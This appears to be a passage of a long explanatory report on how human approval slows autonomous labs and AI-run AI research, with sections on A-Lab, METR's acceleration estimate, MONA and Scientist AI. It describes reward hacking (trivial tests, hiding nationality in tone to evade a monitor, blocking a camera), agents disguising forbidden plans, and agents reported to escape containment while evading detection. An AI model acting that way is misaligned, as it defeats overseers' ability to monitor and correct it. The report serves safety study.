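AutoNav can measure the shape of the ground but not how soft it is. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. People therefore mark possible sand traps as off limits, along with scientific targets and the sample tubes that Perseverance has left on the ground. They also choose the overall route. In 2022 they sent Perseverance 4.8 km around a field of sand ripples to reach a destination 2.4 km away in a straight line.

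An analyst on Earth checks the latest data before each planning shift and decides whether it is safe to continue. In the 2022 campaign, the analyst decided it was unsafe only once, after a software fault restarted the computer mid-drive. The team approved some drives without knowing where the rover was, by adding new waypoints to the end of the previous day's route. The rover covered 700 m over three sols this way.

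People also decide when to relax a safety rule. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its position tracking kept failing, which stopped two drives. For the next drive, the drivers switched off the usual protection and required the tracking to work only once every 20 m. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even after its wheels had spun for 20 m without moving it forward.

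The longer the rover might last, the more caution is worthwhile. NASA has asked the team to prepare for more than another decade of work, or at least 3,500 sols. If every sol is equally valuable, a check that takes one sol is worth making only if it lowers the chance of losing the rover by more than 1 in 3,500. A check may well be worthwhile before a steep, sandy slope, but probably isn't before another 200 m of firm, flat ground. This fits the team's division of work, in which people examine the terrain in advance and the software handles the rest.

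### How a robot laboratory works

A robot laboratory repeats four steps:

1. Propose. Software chooses the next experiment, such as which powders to mix and how hot to bake them.
2. Make. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients.
3. Measure. An instrument examines the product, and software interprets the result.
4. Update. The software uses the result to choose a better experiment.

The whole loop can run day and night. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California says its A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. That figure compares robots with manual work, so it doesn't measure what is lost by requiring human approval.

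Suppose a laboratory makes seven samples in each eight-hour cycle, or 21 a day, the pace A-Lab reported. Suppose also that a scientist needs half an hour to study the results and approve the next cycle.

| Who approves the next cycle | Cycles a week | Samples a week |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21 | 147 |
| Scientists on call day and night | about 20 | about 138 |
| One scientist, weekdays from 9 to 6 | 10 | 70 |
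| One scientist, weekdays from 9 to 5 | 5 | 35 |

With the shortest working day, approval reduces the laboratory's output by 76%, though it takes the scientist only two and a half hours a week. The first cycle starts at 9:30 and finishes at 5:30, after the scientist has gone home. If the scientist stays until 6, output doubles because a second cycle can run overnight. Approving several cycles at once, within set limits on ingredients and temperatures, could also avoid most of the loss. The loss from waiting overnight is greater when experiments are shorter, as in AI research, where a test may take minutes.

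### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had worked by itself for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. The title originally said "novel materials" rather than "inorganic materials". Computer calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable, and software trained on published research suggested recipes. When a recipe failed, A-Lab could try another.

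A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify what it had made. X-rays scatter off the regular rows of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks, which software compares with the pattern expected for the target. But different compounds can have very similar patterns. For example, a prediction may place two metals in fixed, separate positions in the crystal, while in the real product they are mixed at random. The peaks can look almost the same, but the mixed version may be a compound that chemists have known for decades.

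Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that this had happened to about two-thirds of the claimed successes. They also found other errors in the automatic analysis and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, as Chemistry World reported. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. But he said the aim had been to show what such a laboratory could do.

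The team later analysed the patterns again by hand and published the results in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues). They confirmed 36 successes, judged four inconclusive, and dropped one more compound, which had been in the software's training data by mistake. If that compound also comes off the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. The team also explained that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

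The correction supports A-Lab's chemistry much better than its claim of discovery. The new analysis contradicts the critics' view that most of the products were misidentified. Reviewers examined that analysis, but the team was checking its own work. The claim of novelty was a human error, since people wrote the paper and could have searched for earlier reports of each compound.

Approving every experiment would have been a slow way to prevent this. At an hour each, checking all of A-Lab's roughly 357 experiments by hand would have taken nine working weeks, while checking only the 41 claimed successes would have taken about one. That is little work compared with a dispute that began within months of publication and led to a correction in *Nature*.

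A late check still leaves a problem, because the software uses its own reading of each pattern to decide what to do next. If it wrongly identifies a product as the target, it stops trying other recipes. A person who finds the mistake weeks later can correct the paper, but the laboratory can no longer try another recipe during that run. Checking a sample of results every day would catch some of these errors without holding up the robots.

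### Language models that design experiments

Language models can now propose experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory over six rounds, and had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. People prepared and loaded the chemicals and oversaw the equipment. At one minute per reaction, approving every reaction would have taken a person more than 600 hours, far longer than approving a plan for each of the six rounds.

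In December 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient. Unlike in a robot laboratory, people did the bench work and reported the results to the model, but they did not steer its ideas. Both projects used a model that is now well behind the best. Neither repeated the work with scientists choosing or vetoing experiments, so they don't show whether human steering would have helped.

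An older study, *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019), did make that comparison. People and an algorithm chose experiments to learn when a certain compound would form crystals. The algorithm alone predicted the outcome with 71.8% accuracy, the people alone with 66.3%, and the two together with 75.6%. Leaving people out therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. A laboratory that runs four times as many experiments without them might easily make up that difference. But the study covered one chemical system, and today's models are much better than its algorithm, so human advice may now add less.

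### Limits on AI-run biology

A failed batch of powder wastes a few dollars of ingredients, but a dangerous virus could spread beyond the laboratory. The main safeguards in biology apply whether a person or an AI designed the experiment. American institutions that receive federal health research money must have a biosafety committee oversee most work with modified DNA, and riskier organisms require stricter containment. The committee usually approves a project rather than each sample, so an automated laboratory can run thousands of experiments under one approval. This works only if the software cannot run experiments outside the approved project. Ginkgo's reactions made protein without living cells, so no organism could escape and multiply.

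Another check comes when a laboratory orders DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and hold back suspicious ones. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that many of the designs got past the screening software. After updates, the software caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening delays few ordinary orders, but a laboratory can avoid it by making DNA on its own synthesiser or buying from a supplier that doesn't screen.

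Developers can also limit what a model learns. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model that writes DNA sequences. As intended, the model performs poorly on those viruses, which also makes it less useful for designing vaccines against them. The limit still allows useful work on other viruses. In 2025 researchers used Evo models to design about 300 genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 worked when people built and tested them. But Evo 2 is free to download, so somebody with the missing data and enough skill could remove the limit by training it further.

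## AI research done by AI: what human checkpoints would slow

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs, so an agent can write one, run it, read the result and start the next without loading equipment or waiting for powders to bake, as a robot laboratory must. AI companies have handed much of their own research to such agents, and people's share of the work is shrinking.

### What agents do and what people still do

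Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products and research systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

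People at Anthropic still choose the problems, decide which results to trust, abandon approaches that aren't working and divide computing power among projects. They also review code, though Claude now reviews every proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Even so, human review has become a bottleneck, as it has at other software firms.

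*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) summarises Anthropic's assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, does not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers.

### The price of a checkpoint

If people keep a share *h* of the original work time and agents do the rest *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1/(h + (1 − h)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and agents work 20 times as fast as people:

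| Share that stays human | People's days | Agents' days | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 30% | 30 | 3.5 | 33.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 1.9 |

A checkpoint, where agents must wait for a person's approval, raises *h*, the share of work done by people. If checkpoints raise *h* from 10% to 30%, the project takes 19 days longer and the speed-up falls by 57%. The same checkpoints reduce the speed-up by a larger percentage when agents are faster. If agents worked 100 times as fast as people, the speed-up would fall by 64%, from 9.2 to 3.3.

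When AI shortens a research project, a review that once added little delay can become a significant part of the schedule. A five-day review adds 5% to the length of a project that takes 100 days by hand, but 34% to one that takes 14.5 days. Time spent waiting for the reviewer adds to the delay. If a manager needs only ten minutes to approve an experiment but doesn't see the request until morning, the checkpoint holds up the work overnight.

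The formula overstates how much checkpoints slow research when something else also delays the work. Suppose 20 of the original 100 days go on training runs that agents can't shorten. With 10% human work, the speed-up is 3.0, and raising the human share to 30% lowers it to 1.9. That is a 36% reduction, compared with 57% without the fixed training time. Thomas Kwa applies similar reasoning to coding, arguing that if other work took half the time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double useful output. Agents can also switch to another project while they wait, so a checkpoint that delays one result doesn't necessarily reduce the laboratory's total output.

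### How much faster research has become

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

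The public part of the estimate is based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

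Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost would meet it. So would an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase.

In August Anthropic reported publicly that the acceleration was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report was less certain, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.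 On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not name those models or publish its forecasts.

Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, testing models more rigorously and publishing reports for outside review. It does not make agents stop and wait for people. The measures cost money and use computing power but add little to *h*.

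### From faster researchers to faster progress

METR's estimate also gives a rough ceiling on how much checkpoints could slow research today. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, they would improve at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Banning AI from the company's research altogether would therefore slow progress by about 40%, and checkpoints should slow it less. The loss might be larger at first, since people have reorganised their work around the agents. The ceiling will rise if AI accelerates research further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

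Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for the pace of AI progress to have doubled, researchers must have become much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. The figure must rise as they use up the easier ideas, and Cotra puts it very roughly at ten today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, though people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

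The same model can be used to estimate how much a checkpoint would slow AI progress. Suppose that algorithms and training compute contributed equally to progress before AI began to help. With a human share of 10%, researchers work 6.9 times as fast and models improve at 1.8 times the old pace. Raising the share to 30% lowers these figures to 3.0 and 1.4, so the researchers' speed-up falls by more than half but the pace at which models improve falls by only about a quarter. The quarter is a rough estimate because nobody has measured how far computing power can replace labour. It also leaves out the effect of better models on later research, which would make a long-lasting checkpoint slow progress more.

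### Agents are better at reaching a target than choosing one

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested AI agents on safety research in August 2026, using ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

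The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had never seen. When 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

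Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from each result, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. But the agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human expert's idea, so human direction seems to have added little once the target was fixed.

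In this experiment, though, Chen and colleagues chose the target failures and checked the benchmarks by hand. They warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Choosing research goals seems to be harder for models than running experiments. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse than them at judging which goals to pursue.

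In an internal Anthropic test, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time in 129 research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn. In 127 sessions where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both sets. A model may therefore be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but make things worse if it makes every decision.

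### Where to put the reviewer

In the automated safety experiment, the cost of human review would depend heavily on where a person stepped in. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. If a person took ten minutes to approve each of the 150 attempts, the 25 hours of review would cost $3,750, nearly four times as much as the agents. If a person instead spent three hours reviewing only the winning method, the review would cost $450.

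Requiring a person to approve every attempt would also have caught little that mattered. Software found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 was a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. In most of them, the agents had retrained the same model to try for a better score. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan, and a more determined attempt might get past the software.

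An automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and every winner passed. But a careful look showed that all ten winning models had become worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so the check did not reject the methods. Ten drops out of ten are much harder to explain by chance, and a person comparing the results could see the pattern within minutes.

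People also contribute a lot before the agents start, for example by choosing the benchmarks. Agents given only one benchmark to improve produced methods that didn't work well on other tests, while agents given three to five varied benchmarks produced methods that did. An earlier project, described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, also depended on human choices. Its agents recovered 97% of a performance gap for about $18,000, while two researchers recovered 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

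These results support having people set the targets and examine the winners, while software monitors the steps in between. A third natural checkpoint is just before a large training run, or before agents use one model to train its successor. Such runs are rare enough for people to review properly, and mistakes in them can carry over into later models.

### Proposals to slow automated research

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, "reluctantly" concludes from public information that there is at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Experts at a workshop in July 2025 disagreed about how likely rapid acceleration was, though CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concluded that automated research could cause a major strategic surprise. At least one prominent forecast has since proved too low. The researcher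 Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Clark reports that chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want the option to slow development later and do not propose a limit on its pace now.

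Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It considers a pause by one company much less useful, because another company would take the lead. It also has a commercial reason to keep going. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to investors to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI can improve itself.

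That fear is reasonable for a pause, but a company would lose its lead more slowly with a checkpoint. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival and both are improving at 1.8 times the old pace. If only the leader raises its human share from 10% to 30%, its pace falls to 1.4, and the rival needs about two years to catch up. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in six months. The leader might use those two years to negotiate a common limit, though compounding progress could shorten that time. Verifying the limit would be hard, since Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

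After one year with those checkpoints, models would be about three months behind where they would otherwise have been. Medical treatments that depend on the newer models could also arrive up to three months later, and some patients would die in that time. But doctors and scientists could still use the existing models, and faster AI research can't shorten the years needed to learn how a drug affects people.

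A slower pace gives people more time to find a model's faults before it helps build the next one. Suppose studying a new model's faults takes four months, and a company used to release a new model every six months. At 1.8 times that pace, the next model arrives after 3.3 months, before the study is finished. At 1.4 times, it arrives after 4.3 months, when the study is already done. The slower pace is worth much more if it lets the study finish in time, and very little if the company doesn't do the study.

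### Could safety research be exempt?

An obvious compromise is to slow research that makes models more capable, but not safety research. The automated safety experiment supports this up to a point. The agents reduced real faults cheaply, and benchmarks measured their success, so the results did not depend on the agents' own judgement. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that automated experiments can improve the methods people use to evaluate AI research, which would make it safer to automate harder work later.

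But the same agents, training code and scoring system could make a model better at almost anything if somebody swapped the safety benchmarks for others, so an inspector would have to know what each experiment was for. Even the total computing power spent on each kind of research is hard to verify from outside. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny.

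An exemption would also remove people from some of the work where they are needed most. Many important safety questions have no benchmark, such as whether a model is hiding what it knows. If agents get such a question wrong, a dangerous model may look safe, and the company may trust it. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment much longer. Safety research could then fall behind capabilities research even without checkpoints, because capabilities are easier to measure.

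A narrow exemption would be easier to defend. Agents could work without approval on small open models, with a fixed amount of computing power and benchmarks chosen by people, as they did in most of the August experiment. The exemption would not cover the experiment's most ambitious part, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to correct an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. If this approach keeps working on newer models, it could be among the most useful safety research, but it also lets one AI system shape the behaviour of a more capable one.

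## MONA and Scientist AI: building systems that plan less

A checkpoint limits an AI agent only as long as people enforce it. Two research projects try to use training to build the limit into the system. MONA, from Google DeepMind, trains agents without rewarding them for what their actions lead to many steps later. Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, would answer questions and have no goals of its own. Neither design requires the finished system to wait for a person, but the system never learns some good plans or cannot carry them out.

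### Rewarding a step for what follows

Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. If a chess program gives up a rook and wins twenty moves later, training makes that sacrifice more likely. This is how such systems learn plans that nobody taught them. But an agent can also learn to disable a check so that it can cheat later. Reward hacking is the term for earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

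Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent hacks that take more than one step. Count the present step as 0 and the last as *T*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a₀ that maximises

E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … + γᵀ·r(s_T, a_T)]

Here *s* is the situation at each step, *a* the action and *r* the reward. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over everything that might happen. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops all the later rewards and maximises

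r(s₀, a₀) + A(s₀, a₀)

*A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to. An agent trained this way can still finish a long job, because the overseer approves of early steps that prepare for later ones. Training gives it no incentive to prepare a trick whose use the overseer can't see. As a middle course, designers can give the agent credit for real rewards over the next few steps and use approval to account for later effects.

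### Three small experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, with the same rewards for both.

In the coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, for passing them and for short code, but not for thorough tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model wrote more varied tests and code that sorted the list. It earned less reward, but its code did better on separate tests that did not affect the reward.

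In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the correct answers to match nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing English applicants' finances more gloomily than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants, then using the tone to decide. A monitor checked the summaries for any reference to nationality but gave this agent almost no penalty.

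The third task used a much simpler agent on a grid of 16 squares. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, but the designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the project's released data, a neural network did this 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA, it never did this and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

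Agents trained with MONA gave up reward in all three tasks, but only reward that the designers did not want them to earn. The experiments are therefore good evidence that MONA can prevent harm, but they provide little evidence about how much value it sacrifices, because none of the tasks contained a good long plan that the overseer would have missed.

### Good steps that look bad

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played what became known as Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer could have seen its value in advance.

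An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. With γ set to 1, suppose an agent can take a familiar step or a strange one:

| | Reward now | Later reward | Overseer's estimate of later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar step | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Strange step | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the strange step 10 and the familiar one 5, while MONA scores them 1 and 5. MONA therefore favours the familiar step, which earns 5 points less under ordinary scoring. This is a real loss if the strange step is another Move 37, but if the step exploits a flaw in how the reward is measured, MONA has avoided a hack. The training process cannot distinguish the two cases because the rewards are the same in both.

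How much MONA loses therefore depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's estimates are perfect. If the estimates reflect how well an expert would do from each point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. With poor estimates, it can lose more than the occasional brilliant move. In the box task, when the researchers added a lot of random error to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to do the job at all. Letting it look somewhat further ahead restored good performance without bringing back the hack.

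An overseer can improve the estimates by asking the agent to explain its step, opening a prediction market or commissioning research. But observing the outcome, the most obvious way to improve them, removes the protection. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a separate, fixed copy of the model, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone.

MONA is a poor choice where a computer can score the result exactly, as in Go or a formal proof, because the agent has few ways to game the score and a surprising plan may be very valuable. It makes more sense for an agent told to make money online, which might discover that ransomware is profitable.

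### Who gives the approval

MONA needs its overseer only during training, so the finished agent can work at full speed. But training can involve a million steps, and a person who spent two minutes judging each one would need about 33,000 hours. Another model would therefore have to give most of the approvals, as one did in the coding and loan tasks.

Heath tried this on the box task, with an overseer that learned from examples. The best version never hacked the reward but did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of how much a learned overseer reduces performance, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath's overseer also learned to recognise hacks from examples, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognise them. Nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on a large agent doing real work.

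In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited damage and monitoring would probably catch them. The case for waiting is weaker now. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to evade detection. MONA might not have stopped them, because it doesn't prevent single-step hacks and an agent may have picked up bad habits before reinforcement learning began.

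### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act. The paper proposes a Scientist AI that would have intelligence but no goals, and would only state explanations and probabilities.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and assigns each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions using all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a type of battery keeps failing, and the world model assigns a 70% probability to overheating and 30% to impurities. If a new coating would work 90% of the time if overheating is the cause and 20% of the time if impurities are, its overall chance of working is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%.

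Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including text that reflects their goals and lies. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and estimate separately whether the claim is true.

Such a system could still do much of the thinking in science. It could suggest hypotheses and work out which experiment would best distinguish between them. Cooling the battery would be a good test, because the failures should stop if overheating causes them and continue if impurities do. A scientist would then decide whether to run the experiment, or approve a batch of experiments at once.

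Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to help build safer AI and as a guardrail that checks what other agents propose to do. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the guardrail as a way to monitor and block models that companies already run. The agent would still plan far ahead, but a machine instead of a person would approve or block its proposals, which could save most of the time that human approval takes.

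### What LawZero has achieved

Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero (2026) announced that in July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources to train and test the system's core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany jointly committed up to 300 million dollars to LawZero, according to a Chinese version of the announcement, PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

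The main scientific result of the year is a theoretical one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Training must use a fixed set of data and never reward a predictor for what its answers cause. A predictor that misleads people towards some harmful end could then arise only by accident, and the probability of that is at most

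C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones with similar training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

They argue that *R* is small because a disaster would take many mistakes. In their example, a disaster happens only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail wrongly passes 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake has a 1% chance and all are independent, the chance of making all 10,000 is 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not require independence. But one flaw can cause many mistakes. If 1% of predictors underestimate the danger of flattery, and the harmful replies all flatter the user, the chance of all 10,000 mistakes could be close to 1 in 100.

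Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R* in practice, and that experiments could show that *R* is large but not prove that it is small. They also have no finished method for turning ordinary text into attributed claims. LawZero does not appear to have published results for a complete Scientist AI, so nobody can yet measure how much useful work it would do compared with an agent of similar intelligence.

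### Answers that steer people

A forecast can change events as much as an action can. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast could come true, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

The 2025 proposal was for the system to make forecasts about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This removes self-fulfilling forecasts, but makes forecasts less accurate when many people act on them. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were announced. A separate program then chooses among the forecasts that would come true if announced, using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one.

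Both replies address the fear that a system might secretly try to steer people. Honest answers could still do harm, so the 2026 design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. But 100 answers that each raise the odds by 5% would together raise them about 130-fold. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognise this and say developers must check the total risk separately for each use. The rule also works only if giving no answer is safe, which would not be true for a ship under missile attack.

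MONA has a similar weakness, because an agent can still gain by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and recommend combining MONA with better oversight methods.

### Turning a predictor into a planner

Anyone with access to a good predictor could use it to build an agent:

1. Ask how likely a goal is to be reached after each available action.
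2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
3. Add the result to the question and ask again.

With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, a short program could do this by asking the predictor only 200 questions. The whole system would then have a goal even though the predictor has none.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe much the same procedure and warn that somebody might use it for military or economic purposes. They would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this. The 2026 paper says that its guarantees do not stop people from using the predictor in an agent, and it leaves the safety of such agents to later work.

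An agent built this way has the advantage that its goal is written in a program people can read, whereas an ordinary agent may have learned goals that nobody can find. But an owner who controls the program can remove the guardrail, and agents that do whole jobs may earn much more than tools that only advise. The built-in limit therefore depends on rules about use, and a law that exempted passive systems would still have to cover any program built around them. MONA's limit is no more permanent, because anyone who can retrain the agent can switch back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

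### Discoveries that take months

Some research may need the long horizons that these designs restrict. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that AI systems for biomedical research must reason over days to months and learn from results that are rare, late and unreliable. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can often check an idea immediately, so a system can try huge numbers of them.

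This is less of a problem for Scientist AI than it first appears. A system can reason about events months ahead without acting for months, and Zitnik also wants scientists to choose which experiments to pursue. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that good hypotheses and experiments do not require human-like agency. Scientist AI can also use new results before its next training run, because a scientist can include them in the question. But it gives up learning from experience which research strategies work, because its training must not reward it for the consequences of its advice. Nobody seems to have compared a predictor and an agent on the same long project, so the size of that loss is unknown.

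Slow results make the overseer's job harder under MONA, because someone must judge today whether an experiment will prove useful next year. Grant committees already make such judgements, and they sometimes reject good ideas that look like mistakes at the time, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did. In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants for work on messenger RNA that later helped make the main COVID-19 vaccines possible.

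## RAND's comparison of economies with AI tools and AI agents

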